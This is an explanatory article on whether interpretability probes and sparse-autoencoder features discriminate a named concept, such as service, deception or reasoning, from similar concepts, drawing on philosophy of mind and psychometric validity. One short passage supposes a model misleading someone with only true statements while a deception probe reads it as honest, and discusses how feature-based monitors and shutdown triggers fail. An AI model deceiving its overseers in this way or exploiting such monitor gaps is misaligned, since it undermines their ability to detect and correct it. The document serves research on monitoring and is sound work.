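# Do interpretability features separate a concept from similar concepts?

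## What is the difference between tracking a concept and telling it apart from its neighbours?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings adjusted during training. Nobody writes the steps it takes from a question to an answer, so researchers in the branch of AI called interpretability try to recover them by examining the network's internal states. Much of this work involves finding a quantity inside the network that rises when a concept such as truth, deception or reasoning is present in a text, and naming the quantity after the concept. Readers will assume from the name that the quantity responds to that concept in particular. Often the evidence shows only that the quantity rose and fell with the concept in the texts tested, which could also happen if it responded partly to things that usually accompany the concept.

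### Activations, probes, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network recalculates the list, mixing in information from the surrounding text, until the last layer predicts the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. There are thousands of them at every layer for every token, and researchers can record them all, but they are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore mostly study combinations of activations, which correspond to directions in the space that the activations span.

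A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property of the text. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses parts of speech as an example. Linguists have labelled each word in a set of sentences as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher runs the sentences through a model, records the activations, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly in sentences it wasn't trained on. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, and training sets the weights. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels. Stanford NLP cautions against concluding much more than that, because a classifier can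 also work from a camera's pictures without the camera having learned to classify images.

Whoever trains a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement, because it learns without labels to take activations apart and rebuild them, a contrast that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) draws. An SAE is itself a small network with two layers. The first turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, none of them negative. The second rebuilds the activations as a sum,

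$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises large values of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token. Each direction, together with the number that says how active it is, is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One of the 34 million responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

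A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task or compute one property. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in a small network that had learned the board game Othello. The method starts from one of the network's outputs, such as its score for a particular move, and traces back through the layers to find which features contributed to it and how much each contributed. These features and the links between them make up the circuit.

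### Where the names come from

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the field by where a researcher starts. Some begin with a concept and search the network for components that correspond to it. Others first break the network into components and then ask what each one does.

Probes belong to the concept-first approach because researchers choose the concept before training the probe. For example, a researcher might label reviews as good or bad on service, train a probe on those labels, and call it a service probe. But the probe learns whatever best predicts the labels in those reviews, which may not be service. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own probes, describing a working linear probe as necessary but insufficient evidence that the probe captures the concept, since correlated labels can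 lead it to pick up style instead.

Researchers usually name an SAE feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues present each feature through examples from its 20 most strongly activating texts. They also checked the names of four features, chosen for being straightforward, by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each. The scale ran from 0 (the name is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the name cleanly identifies it). Strong activations received high ratings. At weaker activations, they report, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to similar bridges, other tourist attractions and monuments.

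People disagree about how much those weak activations count against the name. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, by eye from Anthropic's graph, that the name fits less than a tenth of the feature's activations, and that at the median activation the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A commenter replied that removing weak activations changes the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so a fair count would weight each activation by its size. That seems right, but it defends the name only for people who ignore the feature whenever it is weakly active.

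Researchers also use labels to choose SAE features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which researchers run the SAE on texts that contain reasoning and texts that do not, then select the features whose activity differs most between the two sets and call them reasoning features. Although the SAE is trained without labels, this selection depends on the labelled texts, so a feature that responds to some other difference between the two sets can also be called a reasoning feature.

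A circuit is named after the task under study. The analyst defines that task by choosing which inputs to run and which output to trace. If a shortcut works on those inputs, the components that carry out the shortcut are named after the task.

### A probe called "service sentiment"

Restaurant reviews illustrate the difficulty. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) collected 2,299 OpenTable reviews and had people label what each one conveys about the food, service, ambiance and noise. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the service labels and names it "service sentiment". Praise for the waiter raises its score, and so does praise for the food, though by less. The probe is still right about the service in nearly every review, because good service and good food usually go together, and service has more effect on the score when they don't. In these reviews, good food accompanies good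 service about 80% of the time, and bad food accompanies bad service about 73% of the time, according to *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026). In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a toy review from the *CEBaB* paper, the praise for the lobster would raise the probe's score and the complaint about the waiter would lower it.

Real probes behave this way. Klein trained many probes on the activations of two openly available language models, using samples in which food and service agreed nine times out of ten. He tested them on a second part of the restaurant dataset, in which paid writers had changed one aspect of a review and left the rest alone. Changing the service moved the scores of the most accurate probes by roughly the full distance between an average bad-service review and an average good-service one, as it should. Changing only the food also moved the scores. In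 one of the two models, the probes statistically tied for the best accuracy shifted by 54% to 83% of that distance.

These probes track service, since their scores rise and fall with it. Some correlation between the scores and food is harmless, because even a perfect measure of service would correlate with food across ordinary reviews. But these probes do not discriminate service from food, because their scores also change when the food changes and the service stays the same. Psychologists have long applied the same standard to their tests, and they call evidence on whether a test meets it discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression questionnaire, which should not turn out to measure anxiety.

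### Four kinds of neighbour

The probe is named after its target concept, service, and food is a neighbouring concept. Neighbouring concepts can be hard to tell apart for several reasons, and the reason affects how a test must be designed.

Food and service are correlated attributes, meaning that they happen to occur together although neither involves the other. The same is true of occupation and gender in a collection of biographies that Klein also used, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for SAEs, makes the correlation perfect by training a classifier only on male professors and female nurses. The classifier picks up both gender and profession, and its training data contains no evidence of which one the label refers to. In principle, correlated attributes can be separated by finding examples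 that have one without the other, such as male nurses.

A surface cue is a word or phrase that often accompanies the target. Written deductions are full of "therefore", so a feature that detects the word will look much like one that detects deduction. Ma and colleagues inserted a few such tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features that the usual method had identified as reasoning features. A feature for deduction should also stay active when someone rewords the argument without "therefore", and testing this matters as much.

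Some neighbours are broader or narrower versions of the target, as "animal" is broader than "dog". Every dog is an animal, so an example can show an animal without a dog but not the reverse. Researchers can test whether a feature stands for dogs by showing it cats and horses, but to test whether it stands for animals, they need to check that it responds to all of them, including dogs. SAEs are particularly weak here. When one concept implies another, the pressure to keep few features active favours switching off the broader feature while the narrower one is on. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. In their example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of such words but miss "short", because a separate feature for "short" already covers the initial letter. Similarly, an "animal" feature could come to mean "animal, except dogs", and a researcher who read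 only its strongest examples might never notice.

The hardest neighbours to separate may be contrasting concepts that share most of their traits. A novelist who writes that a murder took place in the vicarage knows that this is false and wants people to read it. The same can be true of a liar, who also intends somebody to believe the falsehood. A detector that responds to statements the writer knows to be false will therefore respond to both fiction and lies. Talk about lies is another neighbour of lying, and it can be entirely true, as in an accurate newspaper report of a fraud. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception but warned against making too much of them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. No single word separates a lie from a story, and philosophers disagree about what would make an internal state represent one rather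 than the other.

### AUROC and recall

Papers on this question often report two measures, AUROC and recall. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores rank true instances above other instances. For a detector of good service in reviews, it is the probability that a random review with good service scores higher than a random review with bad service. An AUROC of 1 means that the detector ranks every such pair correctly, 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve, and 0 means that it ranks every pair the wrong way round. Recall is the share of true instances on which the detector fires, meaning that its score is above a chosen threshold. A detector that fires on 90 out of 100 good-service reviews has a recall of 0.9.

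Recall and AUROC can both be high for a detector that confuses neighbours. Recall ignores false alarms, so a detector that fires on every text has a recall of 1. AUROC does reflect them, but only in proportion to how common the texts that cause them are in the test set. Suppose a test includes 100 bad-service reviews, of which 90 also complain about the food and 10 praise it. The probe ranks each of the 90 below every good-service review but does no better than chance on the other 10. Its AUROC is 0.95 overall, but 0.5 when those 10 are the only bad-service reviews in the test. Researchers call such cases hard negatives, examples that lack the target but closely resemble it, and a test set drawn from ordinary text may contain very few of them.

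Looking for the highest scores does not help either, because very high scores are common. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear probes for 164 concepts at successive stages of a model's training. The median accuracy was already 0.998 on the earliest trained version, and at least 145 of the 164 probes reached 0.99 at every trained stage. Scores this close to 1 cannot be used to rank the probes or to tell which of them also respond to a neighbouring concept.

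### When the neighbours come apart

A restaurant chain can use the "service sentiment" probe without harm as long as good food and good service occur together. Suppose one branch then hires a much better cook. Reviewers praise the food, the branch's service score rises, and the manager congratulates the waiters, though they are as rude as before. The probe works as it did when it was tested, but the mix of reviews has changed. The manager has no reason to suspect the score because its label refers only to service.

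People want detectors of deception or faulty code for situations where a mistake does more harm. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers a plan to shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature is too active. According to the post, the feature also responds to many things that are not errors, so the plan would produce many false alarms, and raising the threshold to stop them would let real errors through. A deception probe that actually responds to known falsehoods would flag a short story. It could also give a low score while a model misled someone using only true statements, and whoever was monitoring the score would conclude that the model was being honest.

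## What would make an internal state stand for one concept rather than a similar one?

A feature named "deception" might become active on a short story. The feature could stand for deception and have misfired, or it could stand for something wider, such as statements whose writer knows them to be false, and have worked correctly. The activations are the same either way, so choosing between these descriptions requires a view about what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another. Philosophers of mind have argued about this question for decades in relation to brains.

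### Horses, and cows at night

Many of these philosophers hoped to explain in purely physical terms how a brain state can be about something. According to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue that introduces interpretability researchers to the problem, the philosophers started with correlation, much as those researchers did. On the simplest version, a state is about horses if it reliably occurs when horses are around. Now suppose a man sees a cow at night and mistakes it for a horse. His "horse" state occurs. But if a state is about whatever reliably causes it, and cows at night also reliably cause this one, then the state means "horse, or cow at night". The animal is a horse or a cow at night, so the man has made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn any error into the correct use of a broader concept. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after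 the "or".

The dialogue applies the example to neural networks. A direction in a network's activations might stand for horses and still sometimes misfire. A researcher who collected the inputs that activate it would find some cows, and might conclude that the direction stands for a mixture. So a response to a similar concept does not by itself show that the feature is misnamed. The distinction hardly matters to someone using the feature as an alarm, because a cow causes a false alarm either way. It matters more for fixing the problem, because better training might remove a misfire, whereas a feature with a wider meaning needs a different name.

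### Learning, dependence and use

Fred Dretske, the best-known defender of the correlational approach, answered that learning fixes what a state means. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he described a training period in which a teacher corrects the learner until the state occurs only in response to horses. After that, he argued, the state means "horse" even when a cow sets it off by mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the training period, and that a cow encountered at night during training would also have set off the state. Dretske later argued instead that a state's meaning depends on its function, so a state means "horse" if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated horses.

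To apply this to a trained network, a researcher would need the training data and copies of the network saved during training. They would use these to find out what the state responded to while training was strengthening its influence on the output, and which of those responses reduced the network's errors. Sometimes there will be no answer, because two responses were equally useful. For a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses, responding to gender reduced errors exactly as much as responding to profession. Language models add a complication. As Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, they go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it is unclear whether what a model picks up from a single prompt should also count as learning.

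Fodor's own proposal, asymmetric dependence, does not appeal to history. Cows at night set off the state only because horses do, since the man mistakes the cows for horses. If horses stopped setting it off, cows at night would stop too, but if better glasses kept him from making the mistake, horses would still set it off. The cow connection depends on the horse connection and not the other way round, so the state means "horse".

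One could try this in a network by training one copy until the state no longer responds to horses and another until it no longer responds to cows at night, then checking whether each copy keeps the other response. The result may depend on how the training removes the response. If it destroys the network's sensitivity to horse-shaped outlines, both responses will disappear. If it only adds an exception for horses, the state may still respond to cows at night. Without a principled way to choose between these changes, the experiment can't settle which concept the state stands for. It might even favour "horse-shaped outline" as the meaning, since both responses depend on that.

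Ruth Millikan's account starts from functions that a selection process has produced. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, and the thumping noise is only a by-product. A heart that stops is still supposed to pump, so there is a standard for malfunction that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Millikan's account is distinctive in focusing on the parts of the system that use the state. The state represents the condition that must hold for those parts to do their job in the normal way. A frog's tongue shoots out at any small dark moving speck, but this feeds the frog only when the speck is food, so on her view the frog's state represents food.

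For a network, the equivalent is to look at what the later layers do when the state is active, and when that would have reduced errors in training. Suppose the "horse" state makes a language model more likely to write "saddle" and "neighed". This improves its predictions if the animal is a horse and worsens them if it is a cow, so the state means "horse" and activating for a cow is a mistake. If the state only makes "hooves" and "tail" more likely, it improves predictions for cows too, and there is no reason to prefer the narrower meaning. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejects the appeal to function but arrives at nearly the same test. Someone who confidently expects to see a horse when a flashlight comes on is wrong if the animal is a cow, while someone who expects brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability was using the wider concept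 and is right.

Of the three answers, Millikan's seems the easiest to turn into an experiment, because it focuses on effects that researchers can observe. But it is limited when applied to truth and deception. A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting text, so a model that continues a flat-earther's post with another falsehood is predicting well. By that standard, the internal states that produced the falsehood haven't failed at anything. Fodor raised a related objection to accounts based on selection. Where nearly all small dark specks are flies, a frog that detects specks does as well as one that detects flies, so selection favors neither. Similarly, if two concepts always occur together in a training set, training rewards a model equally for detecting either one.

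### Harding's three criteria

Harding, a philosopher, takes three conditions that most of these theories share and describes how to test each in a language model. She considers a model performing some task and divides the model at one layer. The part before that layer turns an input $s$ into activations $h(s)$, and the part after it turns the activations into an output. She wants to know whether the activations represent a property $Z$, such as whether a word is a noun.

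The first condition is information. The activations must carry information about $Z$, which means that knowing them reduces uncertainty about it:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty afterward. A probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. So a probe whose loss on new data is clearly below $H(Z)$ shows that the activations contain information about the property.

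The second is use, meaning that the model draws on this information to perform the task. To test this, a researcher alters the activations so that probes for $Z$ become less certain (Harding's ablate condition) while probes for every other property give the same predictions as before (the control condition). If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" and "were" in the old proportions, the alteration would have changed something else.

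Her third condition, misrepresentation, is that the activations can be wrong about $Z$. The test starts from an error by the model. For example, BERT, an early language model, might label "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher might suspect that it encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the suspicion was right.

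The misrepresentation condition is the most relevant to the cow example. If a state stands for horses, changing it to "no horse" when the picture shows a cow at night corrects an error, so the model's description of the picture should improve. If it stands for "horse, or cow at night", it was already correct, and the change should not improve the description. The test can therefore distinguish the two meanings, provided that the task depends on the difference.

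How well these criteria separate similar concepts depends on the control condition. Suppose a model predicts a restaurant's star rating from a review. To show that it uses information about the service, a researcher would make the service probes uncertain and see whether the rating changes, while checking that the food probes' predictions stay the same. But the food probes may be no better at telling food from service than the service probes Klein tested, which would make them a poor check. Researchers also can't control for a similar concept they haven't thought of. Harding suggests controlling for many properties, since probes take little compute to train, and running the experiment on inputs where the two properties differ. If the properties are correlated in the training data and nobody can change one while holding the other fixed, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of them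 the model represents. She also says in her conclusion that the criteria do little to determine exactly what a state represents.

### Four standards for belief

It is hard to tell whether an internal state stands for truth or for common belief, because most of the truths people can check are also widely believed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a model's belief about whether a sentence is true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

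Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs. To score it, researchers have to know the answers, so they must use settled facts rather than questions such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. But a settled fact is usually also easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. A state that tracked one of these properties would score as well as a state that tracked truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that any dataset researchers can use will have this problem, since claims get into such datasets by being settled. They had found one such overlap in earlier experiments, when probes that were accurate on plain statements did much worse on negated ones. They say that adding negations to a dataset is easy, but that removing the other properties that coincide with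 truth will be harder.

Coherence means that a model's beliefs fit together and stay the same when reworded. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe equally strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, many properties other than truth also pass this test, including "true and easily verifiable" and "believed by most Westerners". That is right for settled facts, but the star example seems to rule out both. Neither answer is verifiable and most people believe neither, so a state tracking either property should be low for both answers, and they would not add up to 1. Being true in some other possible world, which is also on their list, is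 harder to rule out because the sentences with that property are perfectly coherent, so only accuracy excludes it.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work for every subject, including cities and numbers. This makes the state more useful, because researchers could read off beliefs on subjects they had not tested. It does less to show that the state represents truth, since a state that represents what scientists accept might be just as uniform.

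The fourth standard, use, resembles Harding's condition of the same name. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model recommends a newspaper instead, the state was guiding the advice. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this much harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect depends on what else is happening in the model. For example, a model needs accurate beliefs both to inform someone and to deceive them, but the outputs are quite different. The umbrella example also wouldn't show whether the state stands for truth or for common belief, because most people know what umbrellas are for. A better test would use a claim that most people get wrong, where acting on the popular view leads to a bad result.

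### What examples leave open

The difficulty with truth is one case of a more general problem. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. People rely on the meaning when they label examples, but the labeled examples give only part of the extension. Every concept that sorts those examples the same way fits them equally well. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, illustrates this with a researcher who collects pictures to find a network's direction for "basketball". If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for "orange".

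If we treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a researcher has labelled $n$ of $N$ possible inputs, then $2^{N-n}$ concepts fit the labels, because each unlabelled input can be either in the set or out of it. With only 20 possible inputs and 10 labels, 1,024 concepts fit. Nearly all of these are arbitrary collections that no training procedure is likely to arrive at. The few that cause trouble are natural concepts, such as "orange" or "good food", that a network might well learn.

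Methods that don't begin with labelled examples also have this problem. One technique that Räz discusses compares the part of an image that activates a neuron with regions that a separate program has marked as containing objects such as airplanes. The program has a fixed list of concepts, and the best match on the list may not be the right one. Philosophers of science call this the "bad lot" argument, because the best of a bad lot of explanations may still be false. People who inspect the images themselves aren't limited to a list, but they may see a plane where the network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz thinks combining several methods and using artificial datasets would help somewhat.

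Examples can separate two concepts. An orange traffic cone separates "basketball" from "orange", so a researcher can test which of the two a state stands for and settle the question. But no finite set of examples can establish that a state stands for basketballs and nothing else, because some rival concept will always fit all of them. The only pairs that examples can't separate are concepts that apply to exactly the same things. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so no triangle could show which of the two a state stands for. A researcher would have to look at what the network does with the state.

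### Are all correlations spurious?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that worries of this kind do not seriously damage the case for probing. If every probe a researcher tries fails, that is good evidence that the network carries no usable information about truth or its correlates. He grants that a successful probe may have found something that merely correlates with truth, but says that "not all correlations are spurious", since the activations still carry information about the target, even if indirectly. He compares this to V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process what the eyes see. Cells there respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain treats their activity as information about objects.

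This is correct about information. Suppose that half of all reviews describe good service, half describe good food, and the two agree in 90% of reviews. A state that responds perfectly to food and not at all to service then carries about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information about service. Anyone who uses it to judge the service will be right 90% of the time. If the two agree only half the time, the information falls to zero, though nothing inside the network has changed. Even at 90% agreement, the state adds no information about service for a reader who already knows whether the food was good. So the information about service is real, but it depends on how often good food and good service occur together, which is much less stable than the link between objects and patterns of light.

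On Yetman's description, V1's activity is about objects because the brain processes it as information about objects. A correlation would not establish this, because it is a fact about how the brain uses the activity. The same activity carries even more information about the light on the retina. If carrying information were enough, there would be more reason to say that the state in the example stands for food than for service, and it would also stand for everything else that goes along with good food. Yetman's account of representation also requires that the information enables the system's behaviour towards the feature in question, and that the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. He illustrates the last requirement with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printer's but doesn't represent ink, because nobody's navigation depends on that information.

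However, Yetman leaves out Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong. He argues that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. That is a fair reason to omit the condition if the goal is to show that a network has representations at all, as Yetman's is. But deciding whether a state stands for "horse" or "horse, or cow at night" requires some standard of error, and Yetman says his paper does not address how a representation's content is determined. His reply therefore answers the objection that a confounded probe has found nothing, but leaves open which of the correlated concepts the state stands for.

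### Proxies and vague borders

All of this assumes that one of the candidate names is right. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests that networks may instead have what he calls functional concept proxies. These are parts of a network that give it abilities like those people get from a concept, or better ones, but that sometimes fail in ways a concept would not. A rule of thumb that Yetman mentions for another purpose illustrates the idea. Researchers found that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied on whether the second was made up of words from the first. On ordinary test sets, this rule often gives the same answers as a concept of entailment would, but it also wrongly implies that "the lawyer paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the lawyer".

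In withholding the word "concept", Boge draws on a modest account of concepts that Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels developed from studies of Alex, a parrot who could answer questions about the colours and shapes of objects new to him. On this account, having a concept of one colour requires having a concept of a contrasting colour, and of at least two properties of another kind, such as shapes, with which the colours can combine. Having a concept therefore includes being able to tell it from similar ones. A state that goes up for both good service and good food would not meet this requirement, even if it gave accurate results on ordinary reviews.

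Some proxies may not match any human concept. Boge's problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unconscious cues. An "actually smart" Hans would succeed by using a real and reliable pattern for which nobody has a concept. Freiesleben's example is a texture that is typical of sweaters and predicts them well, though people don't use it to recognise sweaters. If a feature responds to a pattern like this, comparing "sweater" with "cardigan" as labels for it will only show which is less inaccurate.

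One might object that it is unreasonable to expect sharper distinctions between concepts from a network than from the people who label its data. People disagree about whether a friendly but very slow waiter gives good service, and about whether a misleading half-truth is a lie. Learning a concept also comes in degrees, as Freiesleben notes. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition.

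But a test of discrimination doesn't need borderline cases. Praise for the lobster clearly isn't about service, and even people who can't decide whether the slow waiter gave good service will agree that the lobster is irrelevant. If a detector's score for good service moves when only the lobster changes, the detector is wrong about a clear case. Vagueness does limit what a researcher can test with half-truths. A middling score on those isn't an error if people are divided too, so it makes sense to leave them out of the test or compare the detector's uncertainty with people's.

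## How can discrimination between two concepts be measured?

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they also name measurements after things they can't see. If they call a questionnaire score "honesty" or "depression", they have to show that it measures that trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for evidence of both convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. They argued that anyone who proposes a new trait already has in mind how it differs from existing ones, so checking those differences is part of checking the measure.

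### Reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Both kinds of evidence fit into one table of correlations, as long as the researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods. In the invented example below, the traits are service and food in restaurant reviews, and the methods are probes and SAE features. This gives four detectors, one for each combination of trait and method. The researcher runs all four on the same few thousand reviews and calculates the correlation between the scores of every pair of detectors.

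| | Service probe | Food probe | Service feature | Food feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service probe | (0.95) | | | |
| Food probe | 0.80 | (0.94) | | |
| Service feature | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.90) | |
| Food feature | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.70 | (0.91) |

Each value in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between a detector and a near copy of it, such as a second probe trained on a different sample of reviews. A detector that correlates weakly with its near copy is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else.

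The convergent evidence consists of the correlations between detectors of the same concept made by different methods, which are 0.60 for service and 0.62 for food. Both are well above zero, so the methods agree to some extent. These values should also be higher than the correlations between detectors that share neither concept nor method, 0.55 and 0.52. They are, but only just. Campbell and Fiske would also like them to be higher than the correlations between detectors of different concepts made by the same method, 0.80 and 0.70, and here they fall short. The service probe has more in common with the food probe than with the service feature. (A further criterion, that the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used, needs at least three traits.)

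Detectors made in the same way tend to share influences that have nothing to do with either concept. For example, two probes trained on the same reviews might both respond to how enthusiastic the writer is. Campbell and Fiske called this method variance and found a great deal of it in psychology. In one study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

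Campbell and Fiske's classic case of failed discrimination is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. But the part on recognising people's mental states correlated at 0.47 with the vocabulary section of an ordinary test of mental alertness, and the part on sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with that test's comprehension section. They concluded that these results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

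*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. It compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. One of them, BBQ-accuracy, is meant to measure bias, but its ranking was more similar to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

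Researchers who train probes rarely produce such a table. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* points out that standard probing leaves every cell empty, because it applies one method to one concept at a time. For instance, a probe for how deeply a sentence's phrases are nested might instead respond to the sentence's length, and the usual results would not show this.

Even in a full table, the correlations depend on the texts as well as the detectors. Suppose that half of all reviews praise the service, half praise the food, and 90% praise both or neither. Two perfect detectors would then correlate at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, the same value that the table gives for the two probes, so that value doesn't show that either probe responds to the wrong concept. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes a similar difficulty with a related method, which checks whether a measure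 predicts outcomes of its own concept better than outcomes of another. The method provides no principled threshold for when a correlation is too high.

Mechanistic Validity suggests checking whether the probe for one concept gives low scores to examples of another, but this check fails when the two concepts are correlated. For example, to find out whether a probe responds to food in restaurant reviews, a researcher has to compare reviews that differ on food but not on service.

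### Why control tasks answer a different question

The best-known check on probes, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), doesn't make this comparison either. It was designed to address memorisation. A model's activations usually make it easy to tell which word the model is reading, so a flexible probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the model itself made no distinction between nouns and verbs.

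A control task measures how well a probe can memorise labels. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and each word kept its label wherever it appeared. No model could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real part-of-speech labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

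On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with an additional layer predicted 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real labels is slightly higher but is weaker evidence about ELMo, because this probe can memorise more.

Some researchers dispute how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why memorisation should count against a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. That accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe.

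Selectivity can't show whether a probe confuses similar concepts. Two linear probes trained on the same activations might each be right about the service in 90% of reviews, even though one detects the service with occasional errors and the other detects only the food. To measure the control accuracy, a researcher trains a new linear probe on random labels. The result doesn't depend on what either original probe has learned, so both have the same selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the target property, but the second probe is a counterexample because it succeeds by detecting the food.

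Hewitt and Liang's results also show that selectivity and discrimination are separate. They found that their less selective probes often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The more selective linear probes did better on these names but were worse at telling adjectives from nouns.

### Leakage, conflict and edit shift

Klein defines several measures that compare a target with a named nuisance. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ the nuisance, where each is either 1 or 0. In the restaurant example, $T = 1$ if the service is good and $N = 1$ if the food is good. The detector gives each review a score $s$.

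The first measure, leakage, asks how well the score predicts the food once the service is fixed. The researcher takes only the reviews with good service and calculates the AUROC of the score for good food. If the score doesn't depend on the food, this should be about 0.5. The researcher repeats the calculation for reviews with bad service and averages the two distances from 0.5:

$$\text{leakage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{1}\bigl|\,\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T=t) - 0.5\,\bigr|.$$

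Leakage is 0 if the score contains no information about the ranking of food within either group, and 0.5 if the score perfectly separates good food from bad in both groups.

Conflict is the AUROC for the target, calculated only on reviews in which the target and the nuisance disagree. It is the probability that a review with good service and bad food scores higher than a review with bad service and good food. A detector that relies mostly on food will rank the second review higher. Klein treats conflict as a stress test rather than a measure of validity, because all the reviews with good service in this set have bad food, so a detector of bad food would also get a perfect result.

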